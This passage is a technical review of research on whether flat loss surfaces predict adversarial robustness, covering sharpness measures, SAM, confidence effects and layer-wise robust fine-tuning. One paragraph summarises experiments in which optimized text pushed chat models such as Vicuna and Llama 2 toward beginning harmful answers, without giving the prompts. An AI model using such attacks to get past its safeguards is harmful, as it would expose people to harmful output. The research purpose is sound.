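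The eigenvalue also did not correctly rank differently trained models by robustness. Entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find wide regions of low loss, produced a model with an eigenvalue of 5773, almost three times the baseline's, but its robust error of 58.6% was lower than the baseline's.

Stutz and colleagues instead used the same kind of limit as AWP, letting each layer move by at most a fraction ξ of its own length. With B(w) as the set of all weights within that limit, they defined two measures of the robust loss R:

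average-case sharpness = average over random w + v in B(w) of R(w + v) − R(w)

worst-case sharpness = max over w + v in B(w) of R(w + v) − R(w)

Both measures use adversarial images computed for the moved weights. Subtracting R(w) keeps a model from looking sharp just because its loss is already high. The biases count as separate layers, and the batch normalization parameters stay fixed. On the original network and its two rescaled copies, average-case sharpness ranged from 1.21 to 1.36 and worst-case sharpness from 6.48 to 6.50. Stutz and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to randomness in the measurement.

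A limit for each layer does not remove the effect of every harmless rescaling. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each hidden neuron can have its own scaling factor. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with incoming weights of length 1. With ξ = 0.5, the layer may move by about 0.7. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the layer may then move by about 5, five times the length of the second neuron's incoming weights.

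Flatness is also hard to judge by eye from plots. Stutz and colleagues found that training with small batches, or with the Adam optimizer, made models more robust without making their loss curves look flatter. An AWP model looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones. Researchers still rely on such plots. For example, *AdaGAT* (Liu et al., 2025) presents a visibly flatter surface as a sign that its training method improves robustness.

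### How sharpness related to robustness

Stutz and colleagues trained dozens of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 against attacks of size 8/255. They varied the training method, data augmentation, weight decay, activation function, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Unless they state otherwise, their results are for the last checkpoint, after 150 epochs, so robust overfitting had time to develop.

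They measured everything on the first 1,000 test images, using PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts to estimate the robust loss and AutoAttack to measure the robust error. AutoAttack cannot estimate the robust loss because it stops attacking an image as soon as it finds a successful alteration.

For average-case sharpness, they drew 10 random weight changes for each batch of images, with ξ = 0.5, so the change to each layer could be up to half the norm of that layer's weights. For worst-case sharpness, they searched for the most damaging weight change and image alterations together and kept the worst of 10 attempts. The main text gives ξ = 0.00075 for this search, but the appendix gives 0.003 for its results tables, which contain essentially the same values as the main text. The worst-case figures below therefore probably use 0.003.

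Stutz and colleagues found that, across the models, the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness and 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. When they measured average-case sharpness on the clean loss instead, the correlation was only 0.27, so a flat clean loss is weak evidence of robustness.

| Training | Robust error (%) | Robust loss | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
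|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial (baseline) | 62.8 | 3.91 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With AWP | 54.3 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With AutoAugment | 54.0 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With weight clipping | 56.5 | 1.48 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| With label smoothing | 61.2 | 2.12 | 0.65 | 2.72 |

AutoAugment distorts the training images heavily, weight clipping caps the size of every weight, label smoothing softens the training labels, and AWP trains directly against damaging weight changes. Each of the four made the model flatter and more robust than the baseline, but flatness matched robustness less consistently among them. Despite its training method, AWP had almost four times the worst-case sharpness of AutoAugment, and the two models were about equally robust.

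Worst-case and average-case sharpness can change in opposite directions. Tightening the weight-clipping cap from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the robust error from 59.6% to 56.5% and worst-case sharpness from 7.41 to 4.58, but raised average-case sharpness from 0.26 to 0.41. Choosing the model with lower average-case sharpness would therefore have meant choosing the less robust one.

A mild form of AWP, with its perturbation limit set to 0.001, is a clearer exception. Its robust error was 58.7%, about four points lower than the baseline's, but it was sharper on both measures, at 1.44 and 13.82. Chance may explain part of the worst-case figure, because worst-case sharpness varies between training runs. When Stutz and colleagues retrained the baseline, its worst-case sharpness dropped from 6.49 to 5.1.

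The pattern was more regular within the baseline run, where the measurements agreed with Wu, Xia and Wang's plots. Both kinds of sharpness increased when robust overfitting began, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 60. The Hessian's top eigenvalue also rose during this run, even though it could not rank different models. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids many of the differences in scale and training method that make comparisons between models difficult.

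### Why robust loss and robust error come apart

Label smoothing cut the robust loss almost in half but lowered the robust error by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues saw the same pattern across their models, where reducing the robust loss had little effect on robust error until the loss fell below about 2.3.

A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, since −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If a model gives the correct class a probability below 0.1, some other class must have more than 0.1, so the model is wrong. Raising the correct class's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 reduces the loss on that image from 6.9 to 3.0, but the model still misclassifies it.

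The baseline's robust loss of 3.91 averages low losses on images it classifies correctly and very high losses on images it misclassifies. PGD fooled it on 61% of the test images. If those images accounted for nearly all of the loss, they would average about 6.4 each, or a probability of roughly 0.2% for the correct class. A training method can reduce the robust loss substantially just by making the wrong answers less confident.

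The same caution applies to sharpness, which is also a difference in loss. Random weight changes raised the baseline's robust loss from 3.91 to about 5.1, and some of that increase may come from images it already misclassified. The AWP model's loss rose from 1.31 to about 1.7, a range where changes in loss are more likely to affect the error. Measuring robust error after these weight changes would show how many more images each model gets wrong.

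### Does flatness cause the robustness?

A correlation across differently trained models does not show that flatness made some of them more robust. Flatness and robustness could both depend on how closely each network fitted its training images, as they could in Wu, Xia and Wang's plots. Robust error on the training images was 10.7% for the baseline, but 43.1% with AWP and 47.9% with AutoAugment.

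How closely a model fits the training images does not explain all of the results. Label smoothing provides partial evidence of this. Its training robust error, 8.0%, was slightly lower than the baseline's, and it roughly halved average-case sharpness but improved robust error only slightly. TRADES also fitted the training images closely, with a training robust error of 15.8%, yet it had low average-case sharpness, 0.57, and a test robust error of 56.7%.

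Methods designed to find flat regions provide somewhat better evidence of causation. Entropy-SGD had the lowest average-case sharpness of the main models, 0.28, and lowered robust error by about four points from the baseline. AWP had a higher sharpness, 0.35, but lowered robust error by 8.5 points. Both methods also raised training error, so neither changed flatness alone.

Stutz and colleagues grouped their main models by robust error at the end of training, and the best and worst groups averaged 54.3% and 61.0%. Early stopping removed most of this difference, bringing the averages to 53.6% and 54.4%. Much of the relationship between sharpness and final robust error therefore reflects how far each model had overfitted. Sharpness may be less useful for comparing the early-stopped models that developers usually keep.

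The paper also tested eight early-stopped models from RobustBench, most of them with larger architectures. As a group, they were more robust and flatter than the paper's own models, which Stutz and colleagues take as confirmation. Among the eight, however, the more robust models tended to be less flat. The model with the lowest robust loss, 1.02, had the highest average-case sharpness, 0.70, and the one with the highest robust loss, 1.98, had the lowest sharpness, 0.08. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is about −0.7 between robust loss and sharpness. The sample is small and the architectures differ, but a relationship between two groups of models need not hold within each group.

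Stutz and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models. Their average-case test directly measures how much random weight changes raise the robust loss, and the increase was much smaller for the AWP model than for the baseline. But fine-tuning does not change weights at random, and its changes may be much smaller than half the norm of each layer's weights, the scale used in that test.

### A challenge from larger and fine-tuned models

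*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) presents the strongest challenge to flatness as a general predictor. It tests whether removing the rescaling problem is enough to make sharpness a reliable predictor. The paper studies the clean loss and accuracy on unattacked inputs, so its results do not contradict the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found for the robust loss.

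Their measure limits every weight separately, in proportion to its own size:

max over |vᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| of L(w + v) − L(w)

Here L is the clean loss on small batches of training data. Individual limits also cancel neuron-by-neuron rescaling, which a limit for each layer does not cancel.

Sharpness still depends on the scale of the class scores. Once a classifier gets all its training examples right, multiplying its scores by a constant above 1 makes it more confident and reduces both the loss and the sharpness without changing any decision. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore computed sharpness both with and without dividing the scores by their spread.

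They compared only models with the same architecture, measured on the same training data. If sharpness predicts performance, sharper models should have higher test error, so Kendall's τ should be clearly positive. The table gives τ for worst-case sharpness at one perturbation size per group.

| Models | Sharpness with normalized scores | Sharpness without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
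| Vision transformers pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| A CLIP model and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text. BERT is a language model, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. No group shows a strong positive correlation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the weaker idea that the flattest models do well, but found no consistent support for it.

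The result depended on the definition of sharpness. For the 56 ImageNet transformers, average-case sharpness with normalized scores had a moderate positive correlation with test error, between 0.42 and 0.46. Without normalization, the correlation was −0.55 at the smallest perturbation size and 0.13 at the largest.

Sharpness was an even worse guide to test error when the test data differed from the training data. For the CLIP models, worst-case sharpness without normalization had a correlation of −0.51 with error on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and −0.58 on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The flatter models therefore tended to make more mistakes on both sets.

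The BERT models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training data. They performed almost equally well on MNLI but very differently on HANS, a set of examples that tests whether models rely on superficial word overlap. On one part of HANS, error ranged from about 45% to 95%, but worst-case sharpness was barely related to these differences.

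### The role of the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues considered whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training explained the poor results. They trained 200 ResNet-18 models and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter models had clearly lower test error. This relationship did not hold when they compared models with different augmentation. Among vision transformers, the relationship between sharpness and test error was not strongly positive even with the same augmentation.

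Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error, and higher rates tended to produce flatter models. In ResNets trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves accuracy on new images, so flatter models also tend to be more accurate. In fine-tuning CLIP, a high rate changes more of the features the model learned from its much larger original dataset, which can make it flatter but less accurate on unfamiliar images.

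The CLIP experiment measured sharpness after fine-tuning, and the models at flatter endpoints tended to have lost more of their earlier ability, so a flat endpoint is no evidence that a model has kept what it knew at the start. Measuring sharpness before fine-tuning would instead show how much damage a given displacement of the weights would do.

A simple model shows why no single definition of sharpness works in every setting. Each of its coefficients is the product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sharpness of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, at 1 against 0.5. Average-case sharpness favours the right kind of solution when only a few inputs matter,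 while worst-case sharpness does so when many inputs matter equally.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against treating flatness as good in itself. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet, VGG and vision-transformer models on standard image datasets and measured their sharpness, using measures that include two designed to be unaffected by layer rescaling. Weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often produced models that were sharper but more accurate, better calibrated and more resistant to common image corruptions. Flatter models had smaller gaps between training and test performance when trained without such regularization, but not when trained with both augmentation and SAM.

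Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complex or tightly constrained the learned function is. In their experiments with artificial data, networks that had to draw tighter boundaries between classes became sharper but still classified new examples perfectly. Confidence may also affect sharpness, since unregularized networks usually fit their training data more closely, which flattens the cross-entropy loss. None of these experiments measured the robust loss. Stutz and colleagues did measure it, and found that weight decay and AutoAugment were associated with flatter models.

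*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. In experiments with GPT-2, conventional sharpness did not reliably predict the gap between training and test loss, and with the AdamW optimizer the correlation was strongly negative. The paper proposes a measure based on training dynamics that tracked the gap better.

Other papers have tried to improve the definition of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) defines it using an entropy of the Hessian, and reports that this measure doesn't change under rescaling and correlates strongly with performance on new data. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers sharpness together with the size of the weights, because a rescaling that reduces one often increases the other. Both papers study ordinary generalization, so neither shows whether a robust model will stay robust after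 fine-tuning.

Transformers also have symmetries beyond simple rescaling, meaning other weight changes that leave the function intact. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sharpness measures for transformers must account for them. For example, an attention layer compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a transposed key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjusting the key matrix to compensate leaves this product unchanged. This can mix the weights together, so limits based on individual weight sizes do not cancel its effect.

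LoRA adds another ambiguity, because doubling one of its two thin matrices and halving the other gives the same fine-tuned model. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined whether sharpness predicts generalization under LoRA.

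## Models that are flat in weight space and still vulnerable to changed inputs

Stutz and colleagues found a correlation between robustness and the flatness of the robust loss, which already includes the effect of an attack. A stronger claim is that flatness by itself makes a model robust, because a network that tolerates small changes to its weights should also tolerate small changes to its inputs. If this were true, developers could flatten the clean loss with SAM and skip the compute-intensive search for adversarial images.

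### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

The claim is sound for a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the output changes from Wx to Wx + Wδ. A change V to the weights can produce the same output from the original input:

V = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

The weight change V has the same effect at x as the input change δ because Vx = Wδ. The norm of V is at most ‖W‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖, so a 1% change to the input corresponds to a change of at most 1% to the weights. If no weight change of that size raises the loss at x by much, no 1% input change does either. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from an informal version of this argument and examine why it is too simple for real networks.

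One problem is that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) usually changes each layer by 0.5% of its norm or less, while changing every pixel of a uniform mid-grey image by 8/255 changes the image by about 6% of its norm. Flatness at AWP's scale would therefore cover input changes less than a tenth as large as the attacker's.

V also depends on x. An attacker can alter every image differently, but a sharpness measurement usually applies one weight change to a whole set of images. On another image x′, V shifts the output by Wδ multiplied by (x·x′)/‖x‖², which may be close to zero. The average loss can therefore stay low under every small weight change even though each image has an alteration that makes its own loss high.

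In a deep network, the rewriting still works exactly in the first layer, because the input affects the output only through W₁x. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this to relate the two kinds of gradient. For a network with a single output f,

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f with respect to W₁‖

If the network fits its training data perfectly under squared error, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. A small trace therefore limits how steeply the output can change with the input, if the first-layer weights are not too large. In experiments with a fully connected network and a convolutional one, Ma and Ying found that the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to the input were strongly correlated across solutions reached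 with different learning rates and batch sizes.

This bound applies to the slope at the training points. An attack moves a new image a finite distance, and the slope can grow along the way. Ma and Ying extend their result to nearby inputs, but they must assume that the network is smooth enough and that new inputs lie close to training inputs.

The weights in later layers multiply features computed by earlier layers, rather than pixels. The earlier layers may turn a tiny input change into a large feature change, so flatness in a later layer limits the damage from an input change only if something else limits how much the features change.

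*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) instead uses sharpness to bound how much a network can expand the volume of a small region around an input. But volume is a weak guide to adversarial robustness. If a network shrinks a region tenfold in nine directions and stretches it tenfold in one, the volume falls by a factor of 100 million, but an attacker can still use the stretched direction.

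### How much robustness SAM adds

Some experimental evidence supports the claim. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained PreAct ResNet-18 models on unaltered images with and without SAM, which minimizes the loss at approximately the worst nearby weights. They attacked the models with ten-step PGD and compared them with adversarially trained models. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, and ρ is the size of SAM's weight perturbation.

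| Training | Clean | Attack limit 1/255 | Attack limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

SAM raised robust accuracy by up to 16.5 points without reducing clean accuracy. Adversarial training at the smallest perturbation limit raised it by 46.8 points and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. These attacks were also much weaker than the usual limit of 8/255. Even at 2/255, the best SAM model misclassified more than 80% of images.

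Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, added the stronger AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8%, compared with 79.5% and 84.8% for two adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-100, SAM reached 25.4%, 14 points above the 11.4% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The paper's introduction compares SAM's result with a weaker baseline, the Adam optimizer, which reached 3.4%.

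SAM also helped against attacks that do not simply adjust pixel values. Accuracy under StAdv, which bends the image, rose from 35.2% to 54.9%. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels and needs no gradients, it rose only from 10.0% to 14.3%. On a small DistilBERT language model that classifies film reviews, SAM reduced the success rate of one word-level attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

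The gains were smaller with other architectures. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.4 points for a WideResNet and 2.9 points for a vision transformer. On images with common corruptions such as fog and snow, standard SAM did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 32.6% against 34.9%.

Since AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, hidden gradients probably don't explain all of SAM's benefit. It is less clear whether flatness explains it, because the main experiments in both papers compare accuracy and don't measure how flat the models became. Baek and colleagues had also already found that SAM can help with label noise for reasons other than flatness.

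### A toy model with robust and non-robust features

Wei and colleagues propose that SAM makes a network rely more on features that an attacker can't easily change. They illustrate this with a linear classifier for labels y = ±1. One input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Because x₁ is always 1 or −1, a small change cannot flip its sign. The other d inputs have mean ηy and variance 1. Each is only slightly informative, and an attacker can easily shift it toward the wrong label.

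Fix the weights on the noisy inputs at 1 and let w₁ be the weight on x₁. Ordinary training chooses

w₁* = ln(p/(1−p)) / (2η)

Adversarial training with limit ε replaces η with η − ε because the attacker can lower the mean of every noisy input by ε. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, ordinary training gives w₁ ≈ 11. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles this to about 22.

SAM also increases w₁, but for a different reason. Accuracy falls more slowly when w₁ is too large than when it is too small by the same amount, so training for the worst case within a fixed distance of w₁ gives a value slightly above the ordinary optimum.

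Wei and colleagues estimate the new weight as w₁*(1 + 2ε²/3), where ε is now the size of the weight perturbation. At ε = 0.1, that is an increase of 0.7%. This estimate is too high because their proof drops a factor of 2d from an exponent. With the factor restored, the increase is ε²/(3d), or about 0.003% with 100 noisy inputs. The weight still increases after the correction, but the model cannot explain gains of 10 or 20 points in real networks.

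### Relative sharpness and confidence

Walter and colleagues obtained a more precise result by looking only at the final weight matrix, which turns the network's last features into class scores. Write φ for those features, w for the matrix and ŷⱼ for the probability the model gives to class j. They define relative sharpness as the squared length of w times the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to w. For cross-entropy on one input, this becomes

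κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

The three factors are the size of the weights, a term that depends on confidence, and the size of the features. With two classes and a probability of p for the predicted one, the confidence term is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 at p = 0.6 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. If the other two factors stay the same, the more confident prediction looks 24 times flatter.

The formula does not include the correct label, so a model that gives a cat picture a 99% probability of being a cat has the same confidence term as one that gives it a 99% probability of being a dog.

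Larger weights make a model more confident, but they also increase ‖w‖². Multiplying the final weights by about 11 raises p from 0.6 to 0.99 and makes κ about five times larger. Multiplying them by 50 instead reduces κ to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value, because the confidence term eventually shrinks exponentially. Neither change alters which class has the highest score.

### A bound on the loss near one input

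Low relative sharpness does provide some local protection, and Walter and colleagues derive a bound in four steps.

1. Assume that the features change at most L times as far as the input. An input change of length δ then moves them by at most Lδ.
2. If the original features have length at least r, express their movement as a fraction Δ of their length, with Δ ≤ Lδ/r.
3. The final layer is linear, so rewrite the feature change as a weight change of relative size Δ.
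4. Expand the loss in powers of Δ. Assume that the weights are at a minimum, drop the first-order term, and bound the rest.

For k classes, m features and inputs of length at most 1, the result is

rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

The second term remains when κ is zero, so even perfect flatness guarantees only a limited radius. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1, L = 1 and an allowed rise of 0.1, that radius is about 0.08. If L is 10 instead, the radius falls to about 0.0008. Flattening the final layer cannot compensate for earlier layers that greatly amplify input changes. Walter and colleagues intend the bound to show how these quantities interact, not to give a tight guarantee.

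In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) identified an error in the fourth step. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples cancel out, but they need not be zero. Suppose the training set contains the input 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and every example still has a nonzero gradient. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, but the bound allows only 0.000011, which is too low by a factor of more than 210.

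The omitted first-order term is also large in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the final features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the features moved by 0.1% of their length, the first-order term was typically about ten times the curvature term. For every model and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term.

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the slope:

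rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖a‖ + D²‖a‖² / 8

Here a is the change to the features, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. If the model is confident and correct, g is small, so the idea that such predictions are locally stable still holds. A guarantee about inputs also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers amplify a change.

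Opazo also found that networks computing the same function can differ in relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but it can make κ arbitrarily large.

### Attacks that end in flat regions

Walter and colleagues changed the flatness of ordinary CIFAR classifiers without retraining them by multiplying their final weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then tracked the loss during a very weak attack, which the original ResNet-18 withstood on 90.33% of test images. With larger factors, the loss stayed almost constant over a longer distance and then rose sharply. Inputs with lower initial sharpness generally had longer stretches of nearly constant loss, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

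The same trick can make a vulnerable model appear almost perfectly robust. Under standard PGD at 8/255, the original ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. Multiplying the final weights by 100 raised PGD accuracy to 93%, equal to the model's clean accuracy. But the adversarial images that fooled the original model also fooled every scaled version. Scaling had only prevented PGD from finding them. Croce and Hein demonstrated the reverse effect, that shrinking the scores makes PGD work again. Relative sharpness closely tracked PGD accuracy across these models, even though their true vulnerability was the same.

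Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness at each step of a PGD attack on the unscaled models. It rose and peaked near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. As the attack continued, sharpness fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The altered images had reached what the paper calls the "Uncanny Valley", regions where the model was confidently wrong.

These regions have low curvature, but the loss can still slope steeply in them. With two classes, for example, the correct class might have a probability of 0.99 for one image and 0.01 for another. As the gap between the class scores changes, the loss has the same curvature for both images, but its slope is 0.01 for the first and 0.99 for the second. Walter and colleagues describe gradients in these regions as nearly vanishing. That is true of the class probabilities but not of the loss for the correct label, so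 a small weight change could still raise that loss noticeably.

Adversarial training does not remove the flat regions. In *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), attacks at 12/255 on models trained with limits above 5/255 ended in sharp regions, but attacks at 24/255 reached flat ones. The 2025 paper compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model's plateaus were about 20 times wider, but its curvature was similar and if anything higher, at about 1.0 against 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute this curvature to the model's lower confidence. Choosing the model with less curvature would have selected the ordinary one, which is easier to attack.

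The evidence from language models is weaker. The 2024 experiments tested three chat models against text optimized to make them begin a harmful answer. Sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna, the effect was less pronounced for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. The loss measured how far the model was from producing a chosen harmful reply, so a successful attack lowered it, unlike in the image experiments.

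### Keeping robustness that a model already has

These experiments all concern the curvature of the loss at fixed inputs as the weights vary. They are strong evidence against inferring robustness from a flat clean loss, which can coexist with no robustness at all. Fine-tuning raises a different question, which is how much of a model's existing robustness remains after its weights change. A flat robust loss, which is computed with a new attack at every weight setting, could still protect that robustness.

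Confidence can distort measurements of the robust loss too. On a fixed set of adversarial images, the curvature of this loss in the final layer contains the same term, Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ), so most of the curvature comes from uncertain predictions. Images that the model classifies confidently add little, even when the model is wrong.

Multiplying the final-layer weights of an adversarially trained model by 100 may greatly change the sharpness of its robust loss. But if the layer has no bias terms, a given 1% change to those weights flips the same decisions as it did before the scaling.

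## Using layer sharpness to choose what to fine-tune

Measuring sharpness one layer at a time might help a developer find which weights are safe to change, because a developer can fine-tune some layers and freeze the rest. A single sharpness figure for the whole network can't identify those weights. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, called Robust Critical Fine-Tuning (RiFT). The method is meant to recover some of the clean accuracy that an image classifier lost during adversarial training, without reducing its robustness.

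### Scoring each layer

Zhu and colleagues score each layer by its module robust criticality (MRC), where "module" simply means layer. If R is the robust loss, wᵢ the weights of layer i and vᵢ a change to that layer alone, then

MRCᵢ = max over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1‖wᵢ‖ of R(w + vᵢ) − R(w)

This measure is the worst-case sharpness of the robust loss, restricted to one layer. The limit on the weight perturbation is relative to the layer's norm, which cancels the effect of rescaling between layers, as in the measures of Stutz and colleagues. The limit is 10%, which is 20 times the 0.5% that AWP typically allows.

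The score gives an upper bound on the damage from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes layer i by dᵢ, and ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1‖wᵢ‖, then

R(w + dᵢ) − R(w) ≤ MRCᵢ

because dᵢ is one of the changes over which MRCᵢ takes its maximum. The bound therefore holds by definition. It does not depend on the fine-tuning data, and would hold just as well if someone fine-tuned the layer on random labels.

That generality can make the bound very loose. The conference version notes that only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian tend to be large, so fine-tuning may move the weights mostly along flat directions. A low score can show that a layer is safe to change, but fine-tuning a layer with a high score won't necessarily do harm.

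Computing MRC exactly requires searching for the worst weight change and the worst image alterations together. To save time, Zhu and colleagues run ten-step PGD once against the original weights and keep the resulting images fixed. They then raise the loss on these images by gradient ascent on one layer's weights, for up to ten rounds, and pull the weights back if they go past the limit.

This shortcut removes the guarantee, because stored adversarial images can underestimate the robust loss at the moved weights. Gradient ascent may also miss the worst weight change, and the published algorithm stops as soon as the layer reaches the limit. The computed score therefore underestimates MRC, and the true damage could exceed it. The score can still rank layers correctly if it underestimates MRC to a similar degree for all of them.

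In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the scores varied widely between layers. For one layer in the second of the network's four stages, the worst change to the weights raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. For a layer in the last residual block, it raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, from 53.63% to 0.60%.

Another layer lost about the same amount of accuracy but had a different score. Among the most critical layers, a higher score may therefore reflect more confident mistakes rather than a larger number of mistakes.

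The least critical layer also depends on the task. Microsoft's code page for *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* lists the same ResNet-18 layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but a later one for Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It recommends, from experience, choosing among the middle layers.

### From the score to a fine-tuning rule

RiFT has three steps.

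1. Compute the score of every layer and select the layer with the lowest.
2. Freeze all the other layers and fine-tune the selected one on unaltered images from the original dataset. Zhu and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.001 and kept the weights with the highest clean accuracy on test images.
3. Move back in a straight line towards the original weights. With w for the original weights and w′ for the fine-tuned ones, try (1 − α)w + αw′ for values of α between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.05. Keep the point with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original.

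The bound requires the layer to stay within 10% of its norm, but step 2 sets no limit on distance. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the limit. The 10% figure is a rough choice, and a layer may move further without losing much robustness. Interpolation also works as a kind of averaging between two models, which may improve both clean and robust accuracy.

Interpolation shortens the displacement (by 40% at α = 0.6), but step 3 measures robust accuracy rather than distance. In practice, this direct measurement protects the model, and the sharpness score is only a guide to which layer to try.

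Zhu and colleagues tested RiFT on three networks and three datasets. Clean accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 0.48 to 2.53 points and by 1.7 on average. Accuracy on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur also rose by about 1.7 points on average. Robust accuracy changed by −0.02 to +0.10 points.

Robust accuracy is expected to stay nearly constant, since step 3 rejects any point where it drops by more than 0.1. The main result is therefore the gain in clean accuracy under that condition. This gain may be slightly overstated because Zhu and colleagues used test images to choose both the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights.

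RiFT also improved the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 models trained with AWP, which should have a flatter robust loss to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.39 points, compared with 1.98 for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.04 points, compared with 1.64. Flattening the robust loss beforehand therefore did not consistently increase the clean accuracy gained from this kind of fine-tuning.

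### The score against actual fine-tuning

To test the choice of layer, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All accuracies are percentages.

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 | – |
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 | +0.02 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 | −1.15 |
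| Last layer | 83.35 | 52.75 | −0.88 |
| All layers | 83.56 | 52.66 | −0.97 |

Worst-case sharpness ranked the least and most critical layers correctly, so it was useful for choosing between them, but it was nearly useless for predicting how much robustness would remain after fine-tuning. In the most critical layer, the worst-case weight change reduced robustness by 53.03 points, about 46 times the 1.15 points lost in fine-tuning.

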